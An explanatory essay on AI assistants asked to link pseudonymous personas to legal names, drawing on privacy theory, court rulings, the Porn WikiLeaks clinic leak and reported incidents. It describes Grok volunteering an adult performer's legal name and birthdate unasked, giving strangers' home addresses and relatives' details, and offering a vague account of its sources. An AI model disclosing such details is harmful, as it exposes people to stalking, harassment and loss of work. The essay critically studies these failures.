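# Pseudonymous online personas and AI requests to link them to legal names

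## Personas, legal names and the link between them

A pseudonymous persona is a public identity that someone keeps apart from their legal name. Streamers, bloggers, adult performers and anonymous commentators all use them, and most of their audiences never learn their legal names. People who wanted to find out used to have to spend an evening or more searching. Now they can ask an AI assistant in one sentence, and the assistant may already have the name in its training data, work it out from clues or search for it. Whether it should do any of this depends largely on exactly what the user asked and how the name became public.

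### One streamer, four requests

Tidewren is an invented streamer who plays puzzle games four nights a week, argues about housing policy between levels and has 200,000 followers. Her bank, her landlord and her mother know her by another name. Four users ask an assistant about her. The first wants a summary of what she said about rent control last month. The second has seen a name in a chat room and asks whether it is hers. The third lists things she has let slip on stream (a degree, a home town, a sister's wedding) and asks the assistant to work out who she is. The fourth tells it to search the web until it finds her name.

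Tidewren is a persona, meaning the public name, voice, avatar or character under which someone publishes or performs. Her legal identity is the name and civil details by which the state, an employer or a neighbour knows her. The identity link is the statement that the two are the same person. The user who wants the summary doesn't need the link, because Tidewren broadcast everything in the answer under that name. The other three users want the link but ask for different kinds of help. Confirming a link means saying whether a proposed one is true, inferring a link means working it out from clues, and helping to establish a link means searching for evidence of one. A user who asks for confirmation already has a name and is only unsure whether it is right, whereas a user who asks for a search may have no information to start from.

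An assistant can also reveal a legal name that nobody asked for. For example, a user asks when Tidewren streams, and the assistant adds her legal name to the schedule. The chatbot Grok volunteered the adult performer Siri Dahl's legal name in this way. A rule against answering requests for names doesn't prevent such disclosures.

Questions about a persona's public work cannot always be separated from the link to a legal name. Suppose Tidewren argues against rent control and a user asks whether she owns rental flats. That is a fair question about her public work, but nobody can answer it from property records without knowing who she is.

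Deanonymization is finding out who is behind a pseudonymous or anonymous account or text. One method is stylometry, which attributes a text to an author by measurable habits of writing. Doxxing is publishing someone's identifying details without consent, often so that others can reach or harass them. A person who deanonymizes Tidewren but tells no one has not doxxed her. An assistant that supplies her name cannot tell whether the user will keep it private or publish it.

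The computer scientists Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *Anon Terminology v0.33*, define a pseudonym as an identifier of a subject other than one of the subject's real names, and count among real names those on a birth certificate or other official identity document. A person may have several real names over a lifetime. In their terms, "pseudonymous" means only that someone uses such an identifier, while "anonymous" concerns whether others can identify that person. The singer Bono, for example, is pseudonymous but not anonymous. Pfitzmann and Hansen also note that technical means cannot always distinguish a pseudonym from a real name. This matters when a user gives an assistant a plausible first name and surname, because it could be Tidewren's legal name, an older pen name of hers, or a stranger's name.

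People can also know who someone is without knowing their name. Cardiff University's *On Anonymity*, a philosophy blog post, gives the example of a radio presenter who is not anonymous on air but is anonymous when walking down the street. Tidewren's viewers know who she is in the same way that listeners know who the presenter is. For most purposes, an assistant can fully answer "Who is Tidewren?" by describing her channel.

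### Why people keep the two apart

Safety is the most pressing reason. In *Doxing* (2016), the philosopher David Douglas observes that a stranger can use a name to search public records and databases, and an address to turn up in person and learn someone's habits. He separates "deanonymizing" doxxing, which reveals who is behind a pseudonym, from "targeting" doxxing, which reveals where to find them, and "delegitimizing" doxxing, which releases intimate material to wreck their credibility. Deanonymization makes the other two easier. Harassers have used addresses to send unwanted deliveries and for "swatting", a hoax call that sends armed police to the victim's door. Streamers are more exposed to this than most people because they are often at home, live on camera and following a published schedule.

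People also keep their personas separate from their legal names to protect their jobs. Violentacrez, a Reddit moderator notorious for forums of voyeuristic photographs, lost his job after the blog Gawker published his legal name. Employers can also fire people who have harmed nobody, such as a streamer whose politics they dislike or a performer whose line of work they dislike. Relatives can find out too, and some people adopt a persona mainly to keep a parent or a former partner from watching.

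Others want a hearing for an unpopular opinion, or want readers to judge the work without knowing the author's sex, race or class. Douglas notes that some women write online under masculine names to get a fair reading and to avoid abuse. Some people have two careers. Charles Dodgson lectured in mathematics and published *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* as Lewis Carroll, and he did not use either name to make false claims in support of the other.

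### What other people lose by it

The sociologist Gary Marx, whose list of reasons for anonymity Douglas borrows, also gives accountability, reciprocity and eligibility as reasons for identifying people in *What's in a Name?*. All three could apply to Tidewren. If she sells coaching sessions and never delivers them, or spreads a damaging lie about a rival, the injured person needs a name to put on a legal claim. If she interviews guests who appear under their own names, she knows much more about them than they know about her. If she gives medical advice and mentions a licence, viewers have a reason to check that the licence exists. Marx suggests that people who use a pseudonym in personal communication online should say so. This helps the other party judge how far to trust them and puts little burden on the pseudonymous person.

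Douglas allows that exposure can be right if whoever wants to reveal the name meets the burden of proof, the revelation concerns the public's welfare and not merely its curiosity, and it goes no further than is needed to show the wrongdoing. This test does not protect a con artist's alias, a memoirist's invented past, or the borrowed signature of an independent researcher on a study that a drug company designed and ran, but it does protect a novelist's second pen name for a second genre. A later chapter, *Doxing as Audience Vigilantism against Hate Speech* (Douglas, 2020), extends the defence to naming anonymous proponents of hate speech, provided that the aim is to begin drawing the person away from extremism through "reintegrative shaming", meaning disapproval that leaves a way back. It is doubtful that a crowd given the name would often keep to that aim.

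The evidence for the broader claim that people behave badly online because nobody knows who they are, and that real names would improve everyone's conduct, is weaker than its popularity suggests. Matias, reviewing the research, cites a nationally representative 2014 Pew study in which roughly half of US adults who had suffered online harassment already knew their attacker. This suggests that anonymity is not the main cause of bad conduct online, though the study counted everything from name-calling to domestic abuse, and victims who don't know their attacker may have no one to report or sue.

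Most of these needs also involve telling fewer people the legal name than it first seems. A cheated customer needs Tidewren's legal name, and so does the court that hears the claim, but the customer can get the money back without Tidewren's other followers learning it.

### The states a link can be in

Before deciding what to do with a name, an assistant (or anyone else) would want to know how it became available. A link can be in any of these states:

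- Acknowledged: Tidewren has openly made or accepted the link in public, for example by putting both names on a book cover.
- Reported by a reliable outlet: a newspaper has published the link under its own responsibility, with or without her agreement.
- Open secret: many followers know the link, but she has not acknowledged it.
- Leaked: the link escaped from a record that someone was supposed to keep private, as when adult performers' names leaked from a clinic's records.
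- Guessed: somebody has proposed a link from clues, and nobody has established it.
- Unknown: no one outside her private circle has proposed a link at all.

These states describe a link's history, which does not settle whether the link is true, since a guess may be right and a newspaper report may be wrong. The number of people who have seen a name is also weak evidence, because ten thousand forum users can repeat one bad guess. The result is wrongful attribution, which means naming someone as the person behind a persona when they are not.

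The link between a persona and a legal name can also change state, usually by becoming more public. Someone copies a leaked name onto a fan site, a celebrity-biography page copies it from the fan site, and a careless reporter repeats it. A web search then returns several pages that seem to agree, though all of them got the name from the same leak. This is why provenance matters, meaning where a piece of identifying information first came from and how it became available. An assistant can't establish provenance by counting search results. It has to trace the claim back to its source, which often isn't possible.

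### Practical obscurity

People who reveal a leaked or hard-to-find name often say in their defence that the information was already public. The US Supreme Court considered a version of this argument in *US Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). The Federal Bureau of Investigation kept "rap sheets", summaries of arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonments, on more than 24 million people. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group, requested the rap sheets of four members of a family whose company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the records of three of the men after they had died, but refused to release the fourth man's. The journalists replied that they wanted only what was already a matter of public record.

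The Court sided with the FBI. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Stevens found "a vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations might turn up and a computerized summary in one place. The individual facts were public, but the work of assembling them had kept most people from doing so. The Court used the government's phrase for this, "practical obscurity", and treated it as a privacy interest worth protecting. Tidewren's degree, home town and sister's wedding are obscure in the same way. She told her viewers about each of them herself, but months apart and without any of them revealing her name.

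The ruling also led the U.S. Department of Justice, in *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), to tell federal officials to ignore who was asking and why, on the principle that "disclosure to one is disclosure to all". An assistant that cannot check whether it is talking to a reporter or a stalker is in much the same position, so if its policy is to answer reporters, it will in practice answer stalkers too.

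The ruling interprets a statute about government files, so it does not bind newspapers or AI companies. Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but objected to a rule that shielded every private citizen's rap sheet regardless of circumstances. He gave the example of a candidate for Congress with a five-year-old conviction for tax fraud. In Blackmun's view, the candidate gave up any claim to keep the conviction private when he ran for office. Any flat ban on linking personas to legal names will face similar cases.

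Practical obscurity depends on the effort needed to link a persona to a legal name, and that effort is shrinking. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users. The language models in their work rely on the same signals that a skilled investigator would notice, but following them up now takes little effort. It is circular to argue that an assistant does no harm by supplying a name any other assistant could find, because assistants are what made the name easy to find.

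### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum ties privacy to the norms of particular settings rather than to how hard information is to find. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argues that people breach privacy when they take information out of the setting whose norms governed its sharing. She developed this account for surveillance in public places, where older theories could not easily explain what was wrong with watching people in plain view. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five things needed to judge a case: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes (the "transmission principle").

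The standard example comes from medicine. Zimmer (2005) explains in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* that a doctor may share a patient's symptoms and family history with another doctor to help with the diagnosis, but not the patient's name. The flow of information is proper only without the link to a named person. Tidewren's case is similar. She gives her legal name to the company that pays out her subscriptions because it has to report her income. If an employee there posts the name on a fan forum, the subject and the type of information stay the same, but the sender is now acting outside the job, the recipients are strangers, and the terms under which she gave it no longer apply.

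Nissenbaum asks only whether a flow of information is appropriate, and gives secrecy no special value. A user and an assistant can therefore analyze Tidewren's videos in detail without violating her privacy. Her legal name remains protected even though she once told it to a moderator or a convention organizer.

The theory's weak point is its reliance on norms that people may not share. Fans who share Tidewren's name in a private chat follow their own norm, which permits it. Nissenbaum requires norms to be legitimate and ties them to the purposes of the setting, but she concedes that people often disagree about those purposes. People have also had little time to form settled expectations about what a chatbot may tell a stranger. Even so, *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critical article, calls the theory a dominant one, perhaps the dominant one, among policy-oriented privacy scholars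 in law and computer science. American state privacy laws, however, have mostly stayed with "notice and choice", under which a company may do what it likes with data once it has told people and let them refuse.

### Counting right and wrong names

The discussion so far assumes that the name is correct. Researchers measure how often it is with two figures. Precision is the share of identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of identifiable people who are correctly identified. Declining to answer lowers recall but not precision.

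Suppose a tool is asked to name ten pseudonymous streamers, all of whom can be identified from what they have posted. It names five, four of them correctly, and gives no name for the rest. Its precision is four out of five, or 80%, and its recall is four out of ten, or 40%. With a lower confidence threshold, it names all ten and gets six right. Recall rises to 60% and precision falls to 60%. The tool has now linked two more streamers to their legal names, and the number of strangers wrongly named has risen from one to four.

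Lermen and colleagues define recall over "identifiable" people only, meaning those who have a true match among the candidates the tool can search. If two of the ten had no such match, the cautious setting's four correct names would give a recall of four out of eight, or 50%. If none of the ten had a match, every name the tool gave would be wrong, whatever its confidence level.

Unlike in most uses of these measures, a correct answer here may itself be the harm. At higher precision, the tool wrongly names fewer bystanders. At 100% it would name none, but every streamer it named would still lose her pseudonym. A user who asks only about Tidewren sees a name but neither figure. At 80% precision, there is a one-in-five chance that the name belongs to someone who has never streamed.

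## Grok and the legal name of the performer Siri Dahl

In January 2026, someone posted a clip of the adult performer Siri Dahl on X without naming her. Another user tagged Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X, and asked who she was and what her name was. Grok answered that she appeared to be Siri Dahl and added her date of birth and her legal name, which she had kept private for more than a decade. The journalist Sam Cole recounts the exchange in *Ring Is Just Getting Started* (2026), a podcast episode from 404 Media, the technology news site that broke the story.

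Dahl told the podcaster Sheffield, in *Women have remade adult media*, that Grok posted the answer on 20 January and that she found it some time later. *Incident 1443* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the incident to 19 February, which is the day the press reported it.

### A name the user did not need

Grok volunteered the performer's legal name, which nobody had asked for. The user asked for "her name", and Cole takes the question to come from a viewer who wants to find more of the performer's work. That is surely the natural reading, even though a legal name is also a name. The stage name is the one that leads to her work, so Grok had answered the question once it wrote "Siri Dahl".

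Giving the stage name probably did Dahl no harm and may have helped her. OnlyFans, the subscription site where many performers sell their work, is poor at helping people discover them, so they rely on mainstream platforms to attract customers. Dahl has about 433,000 followers on X, and a clip that doesn't name her sends her no customers. Providing even a stage name was still risky, because an unlabelled clip doesn't show whether the woman in it is a performer or a private person whose former partner leaked a recording, and any name would have seriously harmed a private person.

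Grok posts its replies in the public thread, so everyone who read the thread saw Dahl's legal name, including people with no interest in asking for it. Most chatbots would have shown the reply only to the user who asked.

Grok had made a similar mistake two months earlier. Dave Portnoy, the founder of the sports media company Barstool Sports, posted a photograph of his vandalized front lawn, and a user who liked the mailbox asked Grok where it was. Wilkins reports in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address* that Grok replied on 29 November 2025 with what appeared to be the full street address, and that X's counter showed more than 1.3 million views. Portnoy works under his own name, so the reply did not link a persona to a legal name. The user had asked for a location, although naming the state, Florida, would have been enough. In Dahl's case, Grok added a kind of information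 the user had not asked for.

### What happened next

Although the first user had asked an innocent question, others began using Dahl's legal name almost at once. They set up fake Facebook pages and X accounts and posted the name on sites that republish videos stolen from performers. Some used the name to look for her, asking Grok what car she drove and where she lived.

Dahl reported Grok's post to X, whose rules prohibit doxxing, and says the report achieved nothing. She then took the story to 404 Media, where her friend Noelle Perdue wrote it up, and agreed to let the site print her legal name. She formally acknowledged the link by doing so, but only after the name had spread beyond her control, because she wanted to tell the story herself. It would be odd to treat that as permission for every chatbot to repeat the name to anyone who asks. The coverage also made things worse in one respect,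 because X users started asking Grok directly for Siri Dahl's real name, and it told them.

Dahl also tried giving the chatbots a false name. She changed her display name to "Polly Esther Pants" on several platforms and showed Grok a photograph of herself holding a Kentucky driver's licence in that name. Grok accepted it, and she says the other chatbots she tried did too, but they kept giving other people the name they had found online. Correcting a chatbot in one conversation does not normally change what it says in the next. The chatbots' acceptance of an invented name also shows that a chatbot's agreement is weak evidence that a name is real.

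404 Media's discussion of the case mentions no reply from xAI, and none of the accounts describes a fix. *New Name, New Grok* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the company has since become SpaceXAI and released a new model, Grok 4.5, on 8 July 2026. Dahl's experience was therefore with an older version, and finding out whether the new one behaves better would require a new test.

### Why an adult performer has more to lose

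For most personas, the main danger is that followers will find the person behind them. Adult performers also have to worry that people who know them offline will discover the persona. When somebody posts stolen videos under Dahl's legal name, a cousin or landlord who searches for that name can find them without ever having heard of Siri Dahl.

Performers face stigma and violence because of their work, and Cole says Dahl kept her name private partly so that her family would not become targets. Jezebel reported that an anonymous caller falsely told child protection officials that another performer was holding "swinger parties" in front of her children, and officials came to her door. The caller knew little about her private life but had her legal name. The performer suspected the name had come from Wikipedia and believed the caller wanted her children taken away. Someone could also make a false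 report about a puzzle streamer, but a performer's job makes the accusation sound more plausible.

Publicly linking a performer's stage name to her legal name can also put her finances at risk. Major card companies once stopped processing payments for Pornhub, one of the largest porn sites, so Dahl moved most of her work to OnlyFans. A bank with similar qualms already has a performer's legal name on her account. Once the link is public, the bank can connect that name to her films even if her income arrives through an intermediary.

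The link also remains after a performer leaves the industry. Dahl left in 2015 and came back in 2019. If her account is right, an employer who searched for her legal name during those years would not have found it beside her stage name. A performer who leaves after a disclosure like this one has to expect that any future employer can connect the two names.

These consequences don't depend on anyone having acted on the name yet. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, likewise classes Grok's earlier exposure of personal data as itself a harm that has already happened.

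### Where Grok could have found the name

Dahl says that for 14 years she searched for her legal name together with her stage name about twice a week, usually going through a hundred pages of results, and never found a leak. For four years she had also paid to have her details removed from data brokers, which collect and sell personal information. This is good evidence that an ordinary search would not have connected the two names. It doesn't rule out that the connection appeared on a page that search engines didn't index, in a paid database, or in a copy that someone made before a removal request went through.

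The link may have been in Grok's training data, the text from which the model learned. Sheffield guesses that this text included a data broker's files. A model can retain information from a page that has since disappeared, which would fit with Dahl's searches finding nothing. However, she says the brokers' records did not tie her legal name directly to her stage name, so some other document would have had to connect the two. Cole mentions reports that xAI trained Grok on legal documents, but she could not confirm them. Performers' names have also leaked before, from a clinic's records and through public reference sites, though nobody has traced Dahl's name to either.

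Grok may instead have run a live search when the user asked. It appears to search data brokers for home addresses, since screenshots from a test by the news site Futurism list one as the source. But an address search starts from a legal name. To find Dahl's, Grok would have needed a page linking it to her stage name, and she had looked for such a page for years without finding one.

Grok most likely took the name in its later answers from posts on X, which it draws on and where users were by then repeating the name. Cole compares this to the system eating its own tail. Posts on X cannot explain the first answer unless someone had already posted the name there and Dahl had missed it.

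Dahl has also wondered whether Grok got her legal name from her driver's licence. She had uploaded it to X, which asks for one when people report an impersonator. Her suspicion is understandable, but X says it keeps these documents private, and there is no evidence that Grok had access to them.

The evidence suggests that the repetitions came from X posts and news coverage, but it doesn't show where the original answer came from. When Dahl asked Grok where it had found the name, it replied vaguely that the name appeared on sites that aggregate data. That reply is weak evidence, because a chatbot can produce a plausible account of its sources without any record of where a fact came from. xAI could presumably check whether Grok ran a search before giving the original answer. Without knowing the source, Dahl can't ask it to take the name down, and nobody outside the company can tell whether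 the link came from a reliable record or a lucky guess.

### Futurism's test of 33 names

In December 2025, the month before Grok named Dahl, Futurism published Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, which reported a test of how readily Grok gave out home addresses. The reporters gave the free web version the names of 33 people who were not public figures, often adding only the word "address". Ten queries returned the person's current home address, seven returned an old one, and four included a correct work address. A dozen returned details about somebody else, often in a list of people with similar names, and Grok flatly refused once.

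Those counts add up to 34, so either one query falls into two groups or the "dozen" is approximate. Either way, if Grok gave a location for about 32 of the names, only about 31% of those locations were current home addresses. Even that rate is frightening for the people on the list, and the wrong addresses are dangerous too because they could send a stalker to a stranger's home.

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude declined comparable requests on privacy grounds. Harrison Dupré does not say how many names the reporters tried on each, so the comparison shows a clear difference in behaviour but not its size. xAI did not respond to Futurism's questions. Its terms of service forbade users from "violating a person's privacy", but the list of harmful requests in Grok's model card, a document describing how the system should behave, did not specifically mention requests for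 personal information. A rule for users would not have protected Dahl, because the user who asked about the clip had not broken it.

The test is limited evidence about personas. The reporters started with legal names and wanted addresses, whereas the user in Dahl's case started with a face in a video and received a legal name. Grok could do well at the first task and badly at the second. Several people often share an ordinary name, which usually isn't true of stage names, and this may explain many of the wrong people in Futurism's results. A sample of 33 names chosen by reporters also can't establish how often Grok discloses addresses in general.

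In Futurism's test, Grok frequently added phone numbers, email addresses and the names and addresses of relatives, including children's names in one case, when the reporters had asked only for an address. This makes it harder to dismiss Dahl's case as a one-off. A user who gets a performer's legal name from Grok could then ask for that person's address and, by Futurism's figures, would receive a current home address about three times in ten.

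### EPIC's proposals

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, responded to Futurism's findings on 22 January 2026, two days after Grok named Dahl and four weeks before the press reported it. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, identifies three ways in which chatbot companies can contribute to doxxing that relies on data brokers. Their chatbots can give out home addresses, they can explain how to find an address elsewhere, and the companies can lobby to keep the scraping of public records legal. Sherman asks the companies to work on preventing the first two and would like regulators to issue guidance. He has little hope of preventing the lobbying, because the companies depend on scraped data themselves.

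Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide someone's home address. All four refused, but this was an easy test because he had not named anyone. He then asked a harder question, where else he could look, and Gemini named several people-search sites. ChatGPT described the kinds of places where addresses appear, and named ten data brokers only when he asked for them.

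If xAI had adopted the first proposal in its narrow form, Grok could still have posted the same reply about Dahl, because the reply contained no address. Sherman also mentions "related information", which might cover a legal name and a birthdate. But he is concerned with chatbots that supply such details on request, and a filter for suspicious requests would have had only a question about who was in a video to check. The second proposal would not have affected the original answer either. Both proposals could have helped afterwards, when users wanted to know where Dahl lived.

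Of the three changes, only restricting the scraping of public records could have kept the name from Grok before anyone asked a question. Whether that would have worked depends on where Grok got the name, which nobody has established. Sherman thinks this is also the change the companies are least likely to accept.

A more direct safeguard would check the reply before Grok posts it. If a draft contains a performer's legal name and the stage name already answers the question, Grok could delete the legal name. The user would lose almost nothing, because anyone who wants the legal name can ask for it, and Grok can then judge that explicit request.

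Meta's assistant already answers messages for Dahl on Instagram, where she has more than 460,000 followers. She says it will not reveal her real name and refuses requests outside the limits she has set. It directs fans who want to see more of her work to the link in her profile. A performer cannot set such limits on a general-purpose assistant that strangers consult about her.

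## Names of adult performers leaked from a clinic's records

Nobody has established where Grok found Siri Dahl's legal name. The source is much clearer for thousands of other performers, whose names appeared in early 2011 on a website called Porn WikiLeaks. Many of the names had apparently come from the patient database of a clinic that tested performers for sexually transmitted diseases. The names could spread for eight years before the site closed in 2019, so an assistant today may find one on a page that looks respectable. Whether it should repeat the name depends partly on whether a stolen link between a stage name and a legal name ever becomes public information.

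### The clinic and the website

The Adult Industry Medical Healthcare Foundation (AIM) opened in Los Angeles in 1998 and came to do most of the testing for California's porn industry. Under voluntary industry rules, performers needed a negative HIV test from the previous 30 days to film, and producers could check the results in AIM's database. A performer could keep her legal name from viewers and colleagues, but she usually had to register with the clinic to work.

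Porn WikiLeaks, which had no connection with Julian Assange's WikiLeaks, was a wiki with pages laid out like Wikipedia entries, including headings for a performer's childhood school and latest tweets, according to RFE/RL. Reports disagree about how many people it exposed. The Los Angeles Times' *San Fernando Valley clinic investigates possible leaks of porn performers' patient information* (2011) gives more than 12,000 names, published with birth dates and stage names. Chen's *Porn Star HIV Test Database Leaked* (2011), on the blog Gawker, gives more than 15,000. RFE/RL's figure is 23,756, but most of those pages were empty or half-filled, so it overstates the exposure. Only 1,200 to 1,500 performers were working in California at the time, so even on the lowest count, at least seven out of eight people listed had left the industry or worked elsewhere.

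The best evidence that the names came from the clinic is that, according to Chen's report, several performers told Mike South, a blogger who covers the industry, that the site listed stage names they had used only once, when registering at AIM. If a name exists in only one record, its appearance elsewhere points to that record. Better evidence would be hard to get without access to the clinic's servers, but this account reached the press second-hand and covers only the performers who noticed, so it doesn't show that every name came from AIM. Dissent (2011), in *Adult Performers' Real Names, Addresses Posted on Wikileaks-Style Site*, relays the observation that a quick Google search could already reveal similar details about performers.

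In NBC Los Angeles' *Clinic Investigates Porn WikiLeaks Breach*, a spokeswoman for the clinic said that hackers had attacked it, but its lawyer told the Los Angeles Times that he did not yet know whether anyone had improperly accessed the data. The clinic also said it did not hold some of what was on the site, such as home addresses and identity documents, but The Independent's *Adult industry enraged as 'Porn Wikileaks' gives stars' real names* reports that the leaked clinic files included both. It seems more likely that neighbours, colleagues and web surfers added the addresses, as RFE/RL reports. The identity documents could have come from production companies, which US law requires to keep copies as proof of performers' ages.

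News reports also disagreed about medical information. NBC Los Angeles says the site posted performers' HIV status, while The Independent says the leaked database contained no test results. Both could be right if the site's users wrote the HIV claims themselves. A single page might have combined a legal name from the clinic, an address from a neighbour and an invented diagnosis, and a reader could not have told which details came from the clinic.

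### What people did with the names

Some pages showed photographs of a performer's parents with their home address and telephone number. According to South, other pages urged readers to ring the parents and tell them their child was a disgrace. The site linked to the Facebook profiles of the performer Sinnamon Love's children, who then suffered what Jezebel calls horrific harassment. In Input, another performer says that a man learned her friend's address from the leak, got into the friend's gated apartment complex and put up hundreds of the friend's pornographic photographs, even on the washing machines. The story is second-hand, and the address may not have come from the clinic, but the friend would have been in the same danger whatever its source.

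Former performers faced the greatest risk at work. The Independent mentions two cases in the months before the leak in which American schools dismissed teachers over films they had made when they were younger. Those dismissals were unrelated to Porn WikiLeaks, but they show that former performers in ordinary jobs had reason to fear being fired once employers could search for their names.

Porn WikiLeaks' later victims included women who had never chosen a public persona. The producers of GirlsDoPorn, a subscription site, told women that their videos would go only to overseas customers on DVD, then published them online. WGBH (2020) reports that the women's names and numbers appeared on Porn WikiLeaks, and that trolls then spread them to people the women knew. A court awarded the women about $13 million in January 2020.

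According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's log of data breaches (2011), hackers forced the site offline in July 2011, but it came back. In August 2019 the porn company BangBros bought the domain, shut the site down and released a video of someone setting fire to a pile of hard drives. In a statement reproduced by Melon Farmers (2019), the company said the information had been stolen, not "voluntarily submitted". BangBros also admitted that the closure would not remove every link between stage names and legal names from the internet.

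### Legal names on Wikipedia and IMDb

Soon after the closure, Jezebel's reporter checked a list of roughly 50 performers and found a couple of dozen purported legal names on Wikipedia and IMDb, Amazon's film and television database. Alana Evans, president of a performers' union, had searched IMDb about two years earlier. She easily found 40 legal names and estimated that she succeeded about eight times out of ten. Neither search used a random sample, and nobody checked that each purported name was correct. Still, readers trust Wikipedia and IMDb far more than they trusted Porn WikiLeaks.

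Jezebel did not trace these names to the clinic, and some clearly had other origins. The performer Karla Lane's legal name was on IMDb because a production company had once put it in a film's credits by mistake. The director and performer Kayden Kross says hers appeared on Wikipedia before anywhere else online. Jessica Drake found her real name on Wikipedia, but also found other names that people had wrongly presented as hers.

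Kross tried several times to have her name removed from Wikipedia and even paid supposed experts to help. It had been there for years when an editor deleted it in 2019 because the sourcing was poor. By then she had filed several police reports about stalking and harassment, and one stalker had used the name to compile her family tree and note where each relative lived. Jezebel found that Wikipedia's volunteers argued behind the scenes about whether performers' names were accurate and well sourced, but gave little attention to safety. Two other performers told Jezebel that they had changed their legal names or planned to, a drastic remedy that works only until someone links the new name as well.

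IMDb's rules made it very difficult to get a birth name removed. In 2019 it would remove one only if the name was not already widely available, for example on major reference sites, and if the person no longer used it voluntarily, even in private. A volunteer's edit to Wikipedia, a major reference site, could therefore block a request, and a performer who still used her birth name with her family failed the second condition.

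IMDb (2022) later announced that professionals with a free or paid membership could now hide their birth names, and any other names they had been credited under, without asking customer support. A film's page then shows "Credited as a different name" beside the current one. This would have solved Lane's problem. However, IMDb licenses its data to businesses around the world, and the announcement doesn't cover what happens to copies they already hold.

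### The argument that a leaked name is public

Suppose a leaked name is correct and has been online for years, and the assistant had no part in stealing it. The US Supreme Court has twice protected publishers in roughly this position.

In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a reporter copied a rape victim's full name from a police report that the sheriff's department had left in its press room. The newspaper printed the name, although Florida law forbade the media to do so. After it appeared, a man telephoned the victim's mother and threatened to rape her daughter again. The victim sued and a jury awarded her $100,000, but the Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that when a newspaper lawfully obtains truthful information about a matter of public significance, the state may punish publication only to serve "a state interest of the highest order". The Court also objected that Florida's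 law punished newspapers but would not punish a neighbour who spread the name out of malice.

*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) is closer to a leak because someone had broken the law to get the material. An unknown person intercepted a mobile phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union, one of whom talked about blowing off the front porches of school board members. A radio host later broadcast the recording. The Court held that he could not be made to pay damages because he had played no part in the interception and the call concerned a public issue.

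Together these rulings give the best case for letting an assistant repeat a leaked name. The wrong was the theft, and the law can punish the thief, but everyone else may discuss what is true. It also seems arbitrary for an assistant to withhold a name that any search engine will display. Withholding it leaves honest users without an answer and may protect very little, because a determined stalker will look elsewhere.

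The rulings are too narrow to support this argument, though. *Florida Star* concerned a name that the government had released, and the Court declined to decide what happens when a newspaper or its source obtains information unlawfully. It also refused to hold that truthful publication is always protected. *Bartnicki* answered part of the open question, but only for matters of public concern. The majority declined to rule on "domestic gossip or other information of purely private concern". Two of the six justices in the majority wrote separately to stress how narrow the decision was, and cited a case about a sex tape of a famous actress as an example of something the public had no legitimate interest in. Most performers' legal names surely count as private information too.

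More fundamentally, both cases limit what the state may punish, and neither requires anyone to publish. The Florida Star had an internal rule against printing the names of rape victims, which it had broken by accident. An AI company could accept both rulings in full and still adopt a similar rule.

### The argument from provenance

The opposing argument starts from the terms performers agreed to when they registered with AIM. A patient gave the clinic her legal name so that it could test her and tell producers she was fit to work. Under contextual integrity, publishing the name to strangers broke those terms. Someone who copies it from the website a year later hasn't broken into anything, but he is still passing the name on outside the setting for which she gave it, and the passage of time alone doesn't change the terms.

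AIM gave even producers more information than they needed to decide whether they could film a performer. It closed in May 2011, citing its finances, while fighting a lawsuit that accused it of revealing private medical information. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Porn trade group to revive performer STD database*, the replacement database would tell producers only whether a performer was available for work, without showing them test results.

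European law has a rule close to this argument. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to information about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation. One exception covers data "manifestly made public by the data subject", meaning the person the data is about. A performer has manifestly made her films public under her stage name, but if a clinic's database leaks, somebody else has made the link to her legal name public. On the plain wording, the exception doesn't cover that link, however many people have seen it.

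This doesn't settle every case, because the GDPR has other exceptions and requires member states to make room for journalism. A puzzle streamer's legal name reveals nothing about her health or sex life, so Tidewren would normally have to rely on the GDPR's more general rules, which let a company weigh its own interests against hers. But the wording is also useful outside the law, because it is based on who made the information public, not how easy it is to find.

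Wikipedia has written rules on a similar question, though its editors did not always follow them. The May 2024 version of its policy on biographies of living persons says it is often preferable to leave out a private person's name when someone has "intentionally concealed" it, and gives certain occupations as an example. Articles may include a full name if reliable sources have published it widely, or if sources linked to the person suggest that she doesn't object. One reliable source is not enough, and editors may not rely on court records or other public documents instead. Whoever wants to add a detail has to justify it. Kross's name probably should never have passed these tests, but it stayed up for years. A good rule does little to protect a performer if the people applying it only check whether the name is correct.

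Whether the information was stolen can't be the only consideration. If a leak showed that a judge was secretly posting abuse about the people in her courtroom, it would be perverse to ignore the link because someone had stolen it. The reasoning in *Bartnicki* is right for that kind of case. The public has a reason to know about the judge, however easily her name can be found, but nobody has offered a comparable reason for publishing the legal names of 12,000 performers.

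### How a leaked name comes to look respectable

Porn WikiLeaks was openly hostile to the people it named, so any reader could guess that they had not volunteered their details. When someone copies a name from the site to a fan forum or a biography page without saying where it came from, readers no longer have that clue.

The next copy of the name may appear on a wiki. Wikipedia's policy warns editors about "circular reporting", in which an outside source repeats a claim from a Wikipedia article and the article later cites that source for it. An editor who cites a biography page may believe he has verified the name. Someone else then submits it to IMDb, and a licensee of IMDb's data displays it on another site.

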